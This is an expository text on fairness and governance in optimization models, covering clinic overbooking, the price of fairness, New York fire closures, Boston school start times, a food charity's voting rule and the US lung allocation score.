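The waiting in Valley comes from the length of the drive. At medical clinics, a similar disparity can come from accurate predictions about patients. Clinics overbook because some people miss their appointments, and their software may predict how likely each patient is to turn up. The software then looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time.

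Suppose a clinic has two half-hour slots left in the day and three patients, so two must share the last slot. One patient has a 90% chance of turning up and the others have a 50% chance each. If the two less reliable patients share, both turn up a quarter of the time and one of them waits half an hour, so the average total wait is 7.5 minutes. If the reliable patient shares with one of the others, the average is 13.5 minutes. Expected overtime equals the expected wait in each case, and the doctor's expected idle time is 10.5 minutes in the first arrangement and 16.5 minutes in the second.

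Every term in the objective therefore favours putting the two less reliable patients together. They do all the waiting, and only when they turn up. Better predictions don't solve the problem, because the software has a reason to pick those two only if it can tell the patients apart.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied appointment scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments than other patients. With a state-of-the-art scheduling method, the clinic's Black patients would wait about 30% longer than other patients. The team then changed the objective from minimizing everyone's waiting time to minimizing the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest. This removed the disparity at a similar total cost. The team also tried methods that ignore race, but none was both fair and efficient.

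Under the equality objective, the home-visit service made three fewer visits a day, while the clinic lost almost nothing. This is probably because a clinic can arrange a day's appointments in many nearly equally good ways, so a scheduler given a new objective can choose a fairer one. In Valley, every extra visit takes two hours whatever the objective. An auditor can't assume either result and has to measure it.

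The 30% figure comes from one clinic's data, but *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the professional association that publishes the journal, presents it as a finding about healthcare in general. The percentage also doesn't show whether the difference is three minutes or half an hour. If total waiting stays about the same under the new method and Black patients wait less, other patients must wait somewhat longer, although Harris calls the method "a rare win-win-win situation" in the release.

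The legal objection to the new objective is that it lets a patient's race affect which slot they get. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as most clinics do. The Supreme Court applied that law in 2023 when it ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions. A clinic could argue that its objective favours no particular race and protects whichever group would otherwise wait longest, but an opponent could reply that two patients with the same risk of missing an appointment might now get different slots because of their race.

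An objective that looks only at racial averages also raises an ethical objection. Harris argues that current systems penalize Black patients for problems outside their control, such as poor transport. But patients of other races miss appointments for the same reason, and this objective could leave them in the overbooked slots. A clinic might prefer to limit every patient's expected wait or to pay for taxis, though it would have to test whether either one removes the disparity. Whether or not the clinic uses race to make the schedule, the auditor needs data on race to measure the disparity.

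### The price of fairness

The cost of a fairness rule has a standard measure, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define as

price of fairness = (highest possible total benefit − total benefit under the fair rule) ÷ highest possible total benefit.

In Town and Valley, at most 35 visits can be on time, and the equal-rates rule gives 32, so the rule reduces on-time visits by 3 ÷ 35, or about 9%. An opponent of the rule could say, just as accurately, that it raises late visits by 60%, from 5 to 8. The auditor should report the difference of three visits and let readers decide which percentage to use.

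The total benefit lost by choosing a fair plan also depends on the definition of fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues examine two definitions that economists have derived from general principles. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. A plan is proportionally fair if switching to any other plan would cause percentage losses that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains.

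We can apply max-min fairness and proportional fairness to Town and Valley by treating each of the 40 patients as a party and letting a daily lottery decide who waits within each place. A patient's benefit is then the chance of a visit. Max-min fairness gives every patient an 80% chance, which is the even-handed plan. Proportional fairness gives patients in Town a 100% chance and patients in Valley a 50% chance, which is the original plan.

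Under proportional fairness, the original plan stands because switching to the even-handed one would produce no more gain than loss, measured as a percentage of each person's current chance of a visit. Each of the 30 people in Town would lose 20% of their chance, for a total loss of 600%. Each of the ten people in Valley would go from a 50% chance to 80%, a 60% increase, for a total gain of 600%. In effect, proportional fairness gives every patient one hour of crew time, which covers a whole visit in Town but only half of one in Valley. By this definition, the price of fairness is zero and the service has nothing to correct. A manager who hears that a schedule is "fair" should ask which definition the speaker is using.

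Bertsimas and colleagues also prove how high the price can go. Their simplest result covers n parties who could each obtain the same maximum benefit if the others' shares didn't matter. It also assumes that any mixture of two possible outcomes is possible, which the lottery ensures. Under those conditions,

price of proportional fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1) ÷ n,

price of max-min fairness ≤ 1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)².

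For two parties, the limits on the price of fairness are 8.6% and 11.1%, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the first to 6.7%. Limits this low would reassure two hospitals considering sharing a scanner fairly. For 40 patients, however, the original formulas give limits of 71% and 90%, while the actual prices in Town and Valley are zero and 9%. The limits describe the worst possible case, so a service with many patients will learn more from a replay.

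The limits also rise when some parties could benefit much more than others. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that the price can be highest when one party has a great deal to gain and the rest have very little. Bertsimas and colleagues show that if outcomes can't be mixed, the price can come close to 100% even with two parties.

Ignoring fairness can also be expensive, because an efficient plan saves nothing if the people who have to accept it refuse. Flight delays cost US airlines an estimated $10 billion in direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, researchers had designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total, but most remained unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

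### New York's fire companies

In the 1970s New York City closed fire companies partly on the basis of mathematical models, and the dispute over who was harmed has lasted for decades. Fire alarms had almost doubled, from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources barely grew. In 1968 the city formed a research institute with the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had worked mainly for the military. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives the account of the modellers, who included Kolesar, of what followed.

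The department wanted to save lives and property, but deaths are too rare to guide the placing of individual companies. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discuss this difficulty and the use of internal measures of performance as proxies. The main proxy became response time. To estimate it, the team relied on a rule that the average distance to a fire is proportional to the square root of the area divided by the number of available companies:

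average distance = constant × √(area ÷ companies).

Closing one fire company lengthens the average trip by about 3% in a district with 16 companies and by about 15% in a district of the same size with 4. If the aim is to add as little travel as possible per trip, the closure should be in the district with 16, but that district may have more companies because it has more fires.

The modellers knew that efficiency and equality could conflict. Kenneth Rider's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York* (1976) uses one adjustable number to move the plan from the lowest citywide travel time to equal average travel times in every region. Fire chiefs could compare the plans in between before choosing one, so the model is an early example of a trade-off frontier in public use.

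In November 1972, New York City closed six fire engine companies and moved seven other units. *Maye v. Lindsay* (Stewart, 1972), the ruling on a request to stop these changes, reports that the number of engines serving Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant would fall from 72 to 67. Judge Stewart refused to stop the changes but found that the plaintiffs had raised a substantial question. He also called the data on the consequences "sparse", both for the districts losing companies and for those gaining them.

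In December 1974 the city planned to close eight more fire companies. Fire Commissioner O'Hagan explained the method in a sworn statement, which Cannella (1974) quotes in *Towns v. Beame*. The department divided the city into 21 regions with seven types of fire hazard, and used a RAND model to find areas where response times were lower than in similar areas. It calculated how closing companies there would affect distances, times and workloads, then chose which ones to close.

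Witnesses testified that seven of the eight companies served areas where at least 90% of residents belonged to minority groups. Judge Cannella doubted that the number was above five but accepted seven for the sake of argument. He still ruled for the city because it had used neutral data, and he called the location of the closures "a fortuitous circumstance". That is hard to accept given the method used. The city had opened about 20 companies in its worst fire districts between 1968 and 1972, and new companies shorten response times, so a search for unusually short response times would tend to lead back to the same districts.

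Critics charge that the closures helped destroy those neighbourhoods. Wallace (1988), in *A Synergism of Plagues*, counts about 50 units that the city disbanded or moved away from crowded, high-fire areas between 1972 and 1976. Over the same years, the time engine companies spent fighting building fires rose from 44,000 to 63,000 hours. Wallace argues that fires spread through poor districts like a disease, as burned-out families crowded into nearby buildings and landlords abandoned damaged ones, and compares the cuts to ending vaccination during an outbreak. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, go further, arguing that officials withdrew services from these areas deliberately.

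The two sides argued in a journal in 1980. In *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, the Wallaces questioned the modellers' "professional responsibility and competence". The modellers' *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* objected that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations in answer to a paper that barely mentioned New York. Green and Kolesar offer a fuller defence, arguing that the mayor's office had asked for closures and that the models identified those likely to do the least harm.

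Wolfe, a member of O'Hagan's family, defends him in a later rebuttal, *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*. Wolfe points out that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, and that civilian fire deaths in the city fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, despite the rise in fires. The Bronx figures don't rebut the main charge, because they include companies opened before the cuts began. The fall in deaths is better evidence against the critics, though it doesn't measure the loss of homes.

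The records settle some of this. The models influenced the choice of companies. O'Hagan swore to this, and *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (RAND, 1974) confirms that the city based recent changes partly on RAND's analysis. There were other influences, and Green and Kolesar acknowledge that some of them were openly political. The court papers also show that poor districts lost engines in 1972.

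Even the number of closures varies by source. Green and Kolesar report 24 closed locations by 1978 but only ten permanently disbanded companies, while Wallace's count of 50 units includes those that moved.

The records also don't show how many fires the closures caused. Fires were increasing long before 1972, and while the city was closing companies, it also cut the number of firefighters in each one and sent fewer companies to each alarm. Wallace's theory fits the rise in fire damage up to 1976, but it attributes the later fall to a shortage of buildings left to burn, so neither trend could easily have counted against it. A stronger test would compare districts that lost a company with similar districts that kept theirs. Wallace finds that Bronx school districts with more hours of firefighting lost more pupils, with a correlation of 0.86. That is good evidence that fires drove families out,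 but it doesn't link the fires to the closures.

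## Deciding and approving the weights

Like New York's fire chiefs, the home-visit service now has a list of plans to compare, ranging from one in which only Valley waits (30 Town and 5 Valley visits a day) to one in which only Town waits (20 Town and 10 Valley visits). The optimizer can't determine which plan is right, so the service has to decide who will choose and how.

### Who decides what

The analyst should answer the open questions that are technical, such as how long a Valley visit takes or whether the solver finds the best plan in the time allowed. It is a question of value whether three more people should wait each day so that the waiting isn't all in Valley. One test for a question of value is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the answer.

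A few settings, such as the solver's tolerance, involve both technical choices and value judgments. If a technical setting affects who waits, the analyst should take it to whoever is responsible for the questions of value.

That owner needs the authority to decide and should have to answer the complaints. At the home-visit service, the owner should be the director, since the analyst lacks that authority and the operations manager may earn a bonus for keeping late visits down. The director should also record the rejected options. If the file contains only the chosen plan, nobody can tell later whether the director rejected the alternatives or never saw them.

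Owners often don't know what they want until they see what is possible. Lian, in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma because policymakers understand the goals but can't solve the optimization problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the policy context. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, distinguishes between stating priorities first to receive one plan and looking at a range of plans before choosing. Seeing the range first is safer for a director new to the problem, but a scheduler that runs every morning needs its priorities in advance. The service can do both by choosing from the range once, then finding settings that reproduce that choice on ordinary and unusual days.

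Some evidence suggests that asking people once what they want isn't enough. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), language models played principals, parents and others with a stake in a timetable for ten schools. Each role-player had hidden preferences and asked an AI system for a timetable. The system found the role-player's best option 17% of the time after a single exchange, even when the role-player tried to explain everything at the start, and 65% of the time after a conversation. These simulated people had fixed preferences, whereas a real director might change their mind along the way.

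### Four ways to set the numbers

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the owner compares goals two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). Suppose the director rates punctuality as 3 times as important as avoiding overtime and 5 times as important as sending a familiar nurse, and avoiding overtime as twice as important as sending a familiar nurse. These answers conflict slightly, because the first and last together imply that punctuality is 6 times as important as sending a familiar nurse, not 5. The standard calculation produces compromise weights of about 0.65 for punctuality, 0.23 for avoiding overtime and 0.12 for sending a familiar nurse. A separate check flags answers that conflict badly.

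Ratings of importance have no units, so the trade-off the software makes depends on the units the analyst picks. If the analyst applies these weights to late visits and hours of overtime, the software will schedule up to 2.8 hours of overtime to avoid a late visit. If the analyst measures overtime in minutes, the limit is 2.8 minutes, and the director chose neither limit. Pairwise comparison is most useful early on, when a group needs to find out which goals its members care about and where they disagree. The US transplant network used it to gather opinions before setting its weights for allocating lungs.

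Choices between concrete outcomes avoid the problem with units. The analyst asks whether the director would send a nurse 20 extra kilometres to prevent a late visit, then 30, then 40. If the director agrees to 30 and refuses 40, and each kilometre has a weight of 0.50 points, the weight on a late visit should be between 15 and 20. This works well for trade-offs that are common and easy to picture.

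Sometimes no weights fit the answers. Suppose the director prefers the even-handed plan of 24 Town and 8 Valley visits to the plans at both ends of the list. Preferring it to 30 and 5 implies a Valley weight above 2, but preferring it to 20 and 10 implies a weight below 2. These answers conflict because the objective has no term for how the waiting is shared, and the analyst should add one instead of averaging the answers. Anyone who takes weights from a survey also needs to check for this, and to rerun the optimizer with different groups' answers. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) used survey-derived weights and lists as a limitation the extent to which the team explored their effect on the results.

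With a strict priority order, the owner ranks the goals, and the software uses a lower goal only to choose between plans that tie on all the higher ones. If late visits rank above driving, it chooses a plan with 5 late visits and 900 kilometres of driving over one with 6 late visits and 300 kilometres, and would do so even if the first plan needed 9,000 kilometres. Goals near the bottom may never affect the plan, because exact ties are rare. The director can soften the order, for example by allowing one more late visit than the minimum. A strict order suits goals that the owner refuses to trade against others, such as a legal duty to send a qualified nurse.

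Finally, the owner can set limits instead of weights. If the director says that no more than 30% of people may wait in either place, the software schedules 26 Town and 7 Valley visits, with 7 late. A patient can understand that rule and complain if the service breaks it.

But Valley will get only the required minimum, with a late rate of exactly 30% every ordinary day. If illness leaves fewer than 35 crew-hours, no plan can meet the limit, so the director has to say in advance what should give way. A limit is also no more neutral than a weight. Champion puts them in the same category because both build someone's priorities into the search.

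### A food charity's voting rule

All four methods assume one owner with one set of preferences. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent building an allocation rule with several groups at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food, and volunteers drive it to organizations such as food pantries. Dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each handling over 100 donations on a busy day. 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance the recipients' need against the volunteers' driving.

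There were 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session. Everyone except the staff had answered an email from the charity. All but one of the participants were white. Nobody who ate the food took part. The charity had no contact details for these people, who Lee and colleagues thought knew too little about how the service worked, so staff of the recipient organizations represented them.

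Each participant chose between pairs of invented recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in travel time, size, poverty, income, access to food and recent donations. Software inferred a set of weights from each person's choices. Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand, and ten of them decided that the inferred weights represented them better. One staff member prioritized travel time when choosing between pairs, but income and poverty when writing rules.

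For every donation, each participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and a Borda vote combines the rankings. With 100 recipients, a first place earns 99 points, a second place 98, and a last place none. The participants chose to weight the votes unequally, on average giving 46% to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were only three staff members, each had about five times as much influence as a person from a recipient organization. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

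Lee's team replayed 1,760 past donations under the new rule:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 if all recipients get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to any one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
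| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule improved both equity and distance, so the dispatchers' choices can't have been on the trade-off frontier. According to *WeBuildAI*, they tended to pick recipients they remembered from recent donations. Any rule that considered every recipient might have spread the food better, and random selection brought the Gini index down to 32. The replay didn't include a rule written by staff alone, so it's hard to credit participation with the gains. It also couldn't test whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

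Participation corrected the staff's mistaken belief that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some volunteers gave need as much weight as travel time. Participants generally trusted the charity more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted it less, having seen how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's school district consulted roughly 10,000 people, and the timetable that followed lasted 15 days. In 2016 the district spent $120 million on busing nearly 30,000 pupils. One bus can serve several schools in a morning, so the cost depends on how the schools stagger their start times. In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's competition to plan the routes and start times by computer.

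The district wanted to spend less on buses, start high schools later so that teenagers could sleep, and send young children home before dark. It also wanted to protect pupils with special needs and share the popular start times fairly. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* that these goals prevailed over another possible goal, "minimizing overall change in the system".

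The new timetable was predicted to save the district up to $15 million a year and raise the share of high schools starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to 94%. About 54% of pupils in each major racial group would start between 8 and 9 a.m., according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Under the old timetable, only 39% of white pupils started between those hours.

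Much of the burden fell on families with young children. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new start times, and that 17, mostly for younger pupils, would open at least two hours earlier. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside others, would move from 8:30 to 7:15, although the district had promised exceptions for schools like it. One Henderson family already needed almost two hours to get their three-year-old, who had a feeding tube and a nurse, out of the door.

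WGBH (2017) reported that 10% of white, 27% of Latino and 31% of Black elementary school pupils started before 8 a.m. Under the plan, just under half of each group would. The racial gap would almost disappear because early starts would become more common in every group, including the two that already had the most. An auditor who reported only the gap would have missed this increase.

The school committee voted for the change on 6 December 2017, and families learned their schools' times the next day, according to a critical opinion piece in the Bay State Banner. A petition against the plan gathered over 8,000 signatures. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed it, arguing that poorer households would find it harder to adjust. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable on 22 December. Officials had passed over the goal of limiting disruption,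 and Chang wrote in a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The MIT researchers gave their side to Joi Ito, who had co-signed a newspaper article blaming the city's political process. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, by Ito, describes a photo they showed him of the protesting parents. Nearly all the parents were white, though only about 15% of the district's pupils were. The researchers had known that any change would upset some families in every school, but hadn't expected so much anger. Ito says they could have limited the extreme cases, such as schools that would close at 1:30 p.m. He believes parents would have accepted the plan as better overall if they had understood its goals. That may be true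 of some parents, but it doesn't address the objection about poorer households.

Boston published its goals but not their trade-offs, so its case doesn't prove that an organization can be open about its objective and still fail. The district ran a website, a survey and 17 community meetings. But few parents understood that later high school starts meant earlier starts for younger children, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer*. Families also had no way to try out the model and see how a goal would affect their own school. Publishing the trade-offs might not have saved the plan. Goodman concedes that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however well officials explained it.

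San Francisco is a partial comparison. Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, worked with Lian on new times for its 133 schools. They accepted a rough estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. Officials could then tick constraints in a spreadsheet and compare the best options, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. The district adopted a plan in 2021 that saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A student poster, *Surprise?*, reports that families' average satisfaction afterwards was 3.26 out of 5, ranging from 2.90 among American Indian or Alaskan Native families to 3.68 among Pacific Islander families.

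Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, now attribute Boston's failure to stakeholders who felt excluded. San Francisco's experience is consistent with that explanation, but the district had other advantages. State law required later starts, and pupils were learning from home when the district chose the times, so families had less of a routine to disrupt.

### Experts, participants and majorities

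One argument for leaving the weights to experts is that consulting people takes time and effort. Lee's team needed a year and several sessions per person to build one rule. Experts also know more about how the system works, which is why participants gave the charity's staff the most votes. The people who turn up may not represent those affected, as the photo from Boston suggests. A vote can also be worse for a minority than an expert's decision. If all 40 patients voted in their own interest between the original plan and the even-handed one, the 30 in Town would outvote the 10 in Valley, who would go on waiting.

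However, an analyst's expertise is in finding plans, not in judging how many more waits in Town would justify one fewer in Valley. Affected people also know about costs that no dataset contains, such as a two-hour morning routine. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) also argues that the public should take part in designing these systems because public bodies pay for them with public money to serve the public.

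Participation has to mean more than adding up what individuals want. From 2011 San Francisco assigned pupils to schools with an algorithm based on families' preferences, but by 2018 the school board had voted to redesign it. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) explains that the algorithm had failed to produce diverse classrooms, largely because families' preferences were segregated by race and class. The better arguments on each side support dividing the work. Participants should help decide what to count and what nobody should have to bear, experts should work out the possible plans, and the owner should choose one and answer for the choice.

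Even well-informed participants may not have a collective preference to discover. Suppose three people advise the director:

| Adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager, who wants few late visits | Original (30 Town, 5 Valley) | Even-handed (24, 8) | Valley first (20, 10) |
| Patients' representative, who worries most about Valley | Even-handed | Valley first | Original |
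| Nurse manager, who finds the even-handed plan hardest to staff | Valley first | Original | Even-handed |

Two of the three prefer the original plan to the even-handed one, two prefer the even-handed plan to Valley first, and two prefer Valley first to the original. The majority preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the group votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

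In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on voting rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, then either one person dictates the result or the group's order of two options can depend on where people rank a third.

The Borda vote has the second fault. Suppose three of five people prefer the original plan to the even-handed one, so the original plan wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then adds the Valley-first plan. The three rank it last, while the other two rank it second and the original plan last. The even-handed plan then wins with 7 points, against 6 for the original and 2 for the Valley-first plan. Adding an option that was nobody's favourite has changed the winner, which is another reason to record who drew up the list.

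The director can avoid this problem if each person has a favourite number of Valley visits and likes a plan less the further it is from that number. The director can then ask everyone for their number and take the middle one. If five people answer 5, 6, 8, 8 and 10, the result is 8. A majority prefers 8 to any other number, and the person who wants 6 gains nothing by saying 5. However, the nurse manager's preferences don't fit this pattern. Taking the middle answer also doesn't protect a minority. If 30 people from Town answer 5 and 10 people from Valley answer 10, the result is 5. The director should therefore set a minimum number of visits for each place before asking.

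### The approval record

Suppose the director listens to everyone and decides that the late rates in Town and Valley may differ by at most ten percentage points. Before signing, the director should show a draft to a reviewer with the standing to get it changed, which is what bank regulators mean by effective challenge. The final record fits on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To see as many patients as possible on time while sharing the waiting between Town and Valley |
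| Rule | Minimize late visits, counting each as 1, with late rates no more than ten percentage points apart. If patients tie, the one who has waited most often this month comes first |
| Expected result | With 40 crew-hours: 24 Town and 8 Valley visits, 8 late. With 30 crew-hours: 18 and 6, with 16 late |
| Trade-off rates | We accept three more late visits a day (8 instead of 5) to share the waiting. Each extra Valley visit costs two Town visits |
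| Groups who lose | Six Town patients a day, who would have had a visit under the old settings. Two Valley patients a day still wait |
| Options refused | 30 Town and 5 Valley visits, because Valley does all the waiting. 20 and 10, because Town does. Three extra crew-hours a day, which would cut late visits to 5, because we don't have the $180 |
| Dissent | Town patients' representative: six people lose a visit so that three can gain one. Lead nurse: the rule counts an insulin injection and a check-up alike |
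| Technical check | I replayed 20 past days, and the software follows the rule. Signed: the analyst, 4 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or sooner if we add a district or the average Valley visit changes by more than 10 minutes |
| Approval | I have read the dissent and accept responsibility for these trade-offs. Signed: the director, 7 December 2026 |

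## Monitoring and changing the objective after approval

The director approved the home-visit rule (24 Town and 8 Valley visits on an ordinary day) based on the software, roads and staffing of December 2026, all of which will change. Somebody therefore has to keep checking what the rule does and control who can alter it.

### What to watch

The late rates in each place matter most, and the analyst should take them from the crews' records, not the software's plan. Suppose roadworks lengthen a Valley visit from 2 hours to 2.5 and nobody updates the software. It still plans 8 visits in the Valley and 24 elsewhere, which now take 44 hours instead of 40. If the crews drop the last two Valley visits to get home on time, four of the ten people there wait, but the software reports only two. Comparing each input with recent records every month would reveal the outdated visit time.

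A change to the settings can go unnoticed if it improves the total. Suppose the operations manager raises the permitted gap from 10 percentage points to 20. The software switches to 26 Town and 7 Valley visits, so late visits fall from 8 a day to 7. The monthly report looks better, although the late rate in Valley has risen from 20% to 30%.

A new use of the software may not show up in any figure. If the service began refusing new patients whenever the schedule was full, the software would run exactly as before, even though the director approved its rule only for deciding who waits a day.

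Dispatchers need to record a reason for each override, along with who gained a visit and who lost one, because the manager can't tell from a count alone why dispatchers changed the plan. Dispatchers changed 14 of 700 planned visits last month. If one dispatcher made 11 of those changes, the manager should talk to that dispatcher. If several dispatchers made 11 of them to bring insulin injections forward, the objective probably lacks a term for urgency, which was the lead nurse's objection before the director signed.

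### Controls on changes

The service should keep a version history that includes the result of a standard test:

| Version | Date | Change | Made by | Approved by | Test with 40 crew-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 December 2026 | Late rates within 10 points | Analyst | Director | 24 Town, 8 Valley, 8 late |
| 1.1 | 3 February 2027 | Gap raised to 20 points | Operations manager | Nobody | 26 Town, 7 Valley, 7 late |

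The blank approval is easy to spot here, but preventing it would be even easier if the software refused edits without the director's login. Before every release, the analyst should run the same test days, even if the release is meant to change something else. A kidney update, for example, briefly altered the UK liver scheme.

Before seeing any results, the director should also choose the figures that will trigger a review, because it is easy to explain away a bad number afterwards. For instance, a gap of more than ten points in any month could require the analyst to report to the director within a week.

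An expiry date forces a review even if nothing looks wrong, but there needs to be a fallback if the review is late. The director's approval ends on 30 June 2027, and patients will still need visits after that. Going back to the old settings would put all the waiting on Valley again. It would be safer to keep the current rule running and send the overdue review to the service's board.

### How the US lung score got its weights

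American transplant officials have used most of these controls on their score for allocating donated lungs, and have published enough to show which ones worked. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Until March 2023, the rules generally offered lungs first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor, so a patient 249 miles away could come before a much sicker one at 251.

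*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the replacement, a score of up to 100 points that combines all the factors. OPTN's lung committee used several methods to choose the weights. Researchers first inferred the weights implied by the old rules for adult donors, and found that 81% of the priority went to proximity and 10% to medical need. Then 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared goals in pairs. They gave about 40% of the weight to biological traits that make a patient hard to match, and most ranked efficiency low, except for staff of organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals.

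The committee also had the national transplant registry simulate ten sets of weights, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mapped the trade-offs between goals. Three of the simulations varied the weight on placement efficiency, which rewards patients for being near the donor:

| Simulated result over two years | Old rules | 10% efficiency | 15% efficiency | 20% efficiency |
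|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient, in nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |

The committee chose 10%. It gave 25% to survival without a transplant (fewer expected days earn more points), 25% to survival after a transplant, 20% to being under 18, and 5% to having donated an organ. It split the remaining 15% equally among three biological factors, which were blood type, antibodies and height.

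The committee gave urgency and later survival equal weight, in line with the public exercise. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival lowered simulated deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 231, but raised the share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant from 23.44% to 23.71%, or about 14 more people among some 5,100. The committee's choice between these two groups of patients is defensible, and unusually, anyone can look up its expected effects.

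### The error over blood type O

The lung Composite Allocation Score took effect on 9 March 2023. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) describe simulations in which the transplant rate for patients with blood type O rose from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93. But *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that transplants to type O patients fell from 308 in the three months before the launch to 276 in the three months after, while transplants to patients of every other blood type rose.

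The simulation had allowed type O patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, when they need a type O donor. The live software checked blood types correctly, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, so verifying it would have found nothing wrong. The error was in the simulation used as evidence that the weights suited their purpose. Testing the simulation with one type O patient and one type A donor would have exposed the error before the launch.

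The fall alone was weak evidence, because a difference of 32 between counts of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. But the simulations had forecast that type O patients' share of transplants would rise from 45.6% to about 51%, or from 308 transplants to roughly 345. The actual figure was 69 below that forecast, which is hard to put down to chance. Monitors should therefore write down what they expect before a launch, so that they can compare results with the forecast as well as with the past.

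The simulation error had hidden how little the score did for these patients. Blood type had a weight of 5%, but a type O patient received only 0.455 points. The reason is the rating scale, the formula that turns a patient's characteristics into a share of the available points. For antibodies and height, the policy uses

points = 5 × (100^p − 1) ÷ 99,

where p is the share of donors the patient can't accept. This curve stays low until p is close to 1. A patient who can't accept half of all donors gets 5 × (10 − 1) ÷ 99 = 0.455 points, exactly what type O patients received. Nobody could have earned the full 5 points for blood type without being incompatible with every donor.

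On 27 September 2023, OPTN raised the points for blood type O elevenfold, to 5. It also raised the points for type B from 0.2439 to 2.2382 and for type A from 0.0455 to 0.3032. Type AB patients, who can accept any donor, stayed at zero. The weight on blood type remained 5%, so anyone who monitored only the weights would have missed these increases. Before the change, OPTN held a special 14-day comment period. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected that the bylaws did not provide for such a period and that 14 days was too short.

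Lyden and colleagues compared outcomes for adults in the six and a half months on either side of the correction, adjusting for urgency, height, hospital and other differences. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% interval 13% to 47%). It was still the lowest of any blood type. They also estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the launch, with the total number of transplants held fixed:

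| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths on the list |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | About the same | None |

Total deaths barely changed, from 104.5 to 104.6. The correction shifted transplants and risk between patients, as OPTN intended, but a report on total deaths would have shown almost no effect. Lyden and colleagues call this estimate exploratory, and they can't fully separate the correction from other changes over the same months. Most of them also work with the registry that ran the faulty simulation, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

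The correction also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients, although the points for height hadn't changed. Before the correction, a patient 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 1.65 times that of a similar patient 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42. Monitors therefore have to watch groups that a change wasn't meant to affect.

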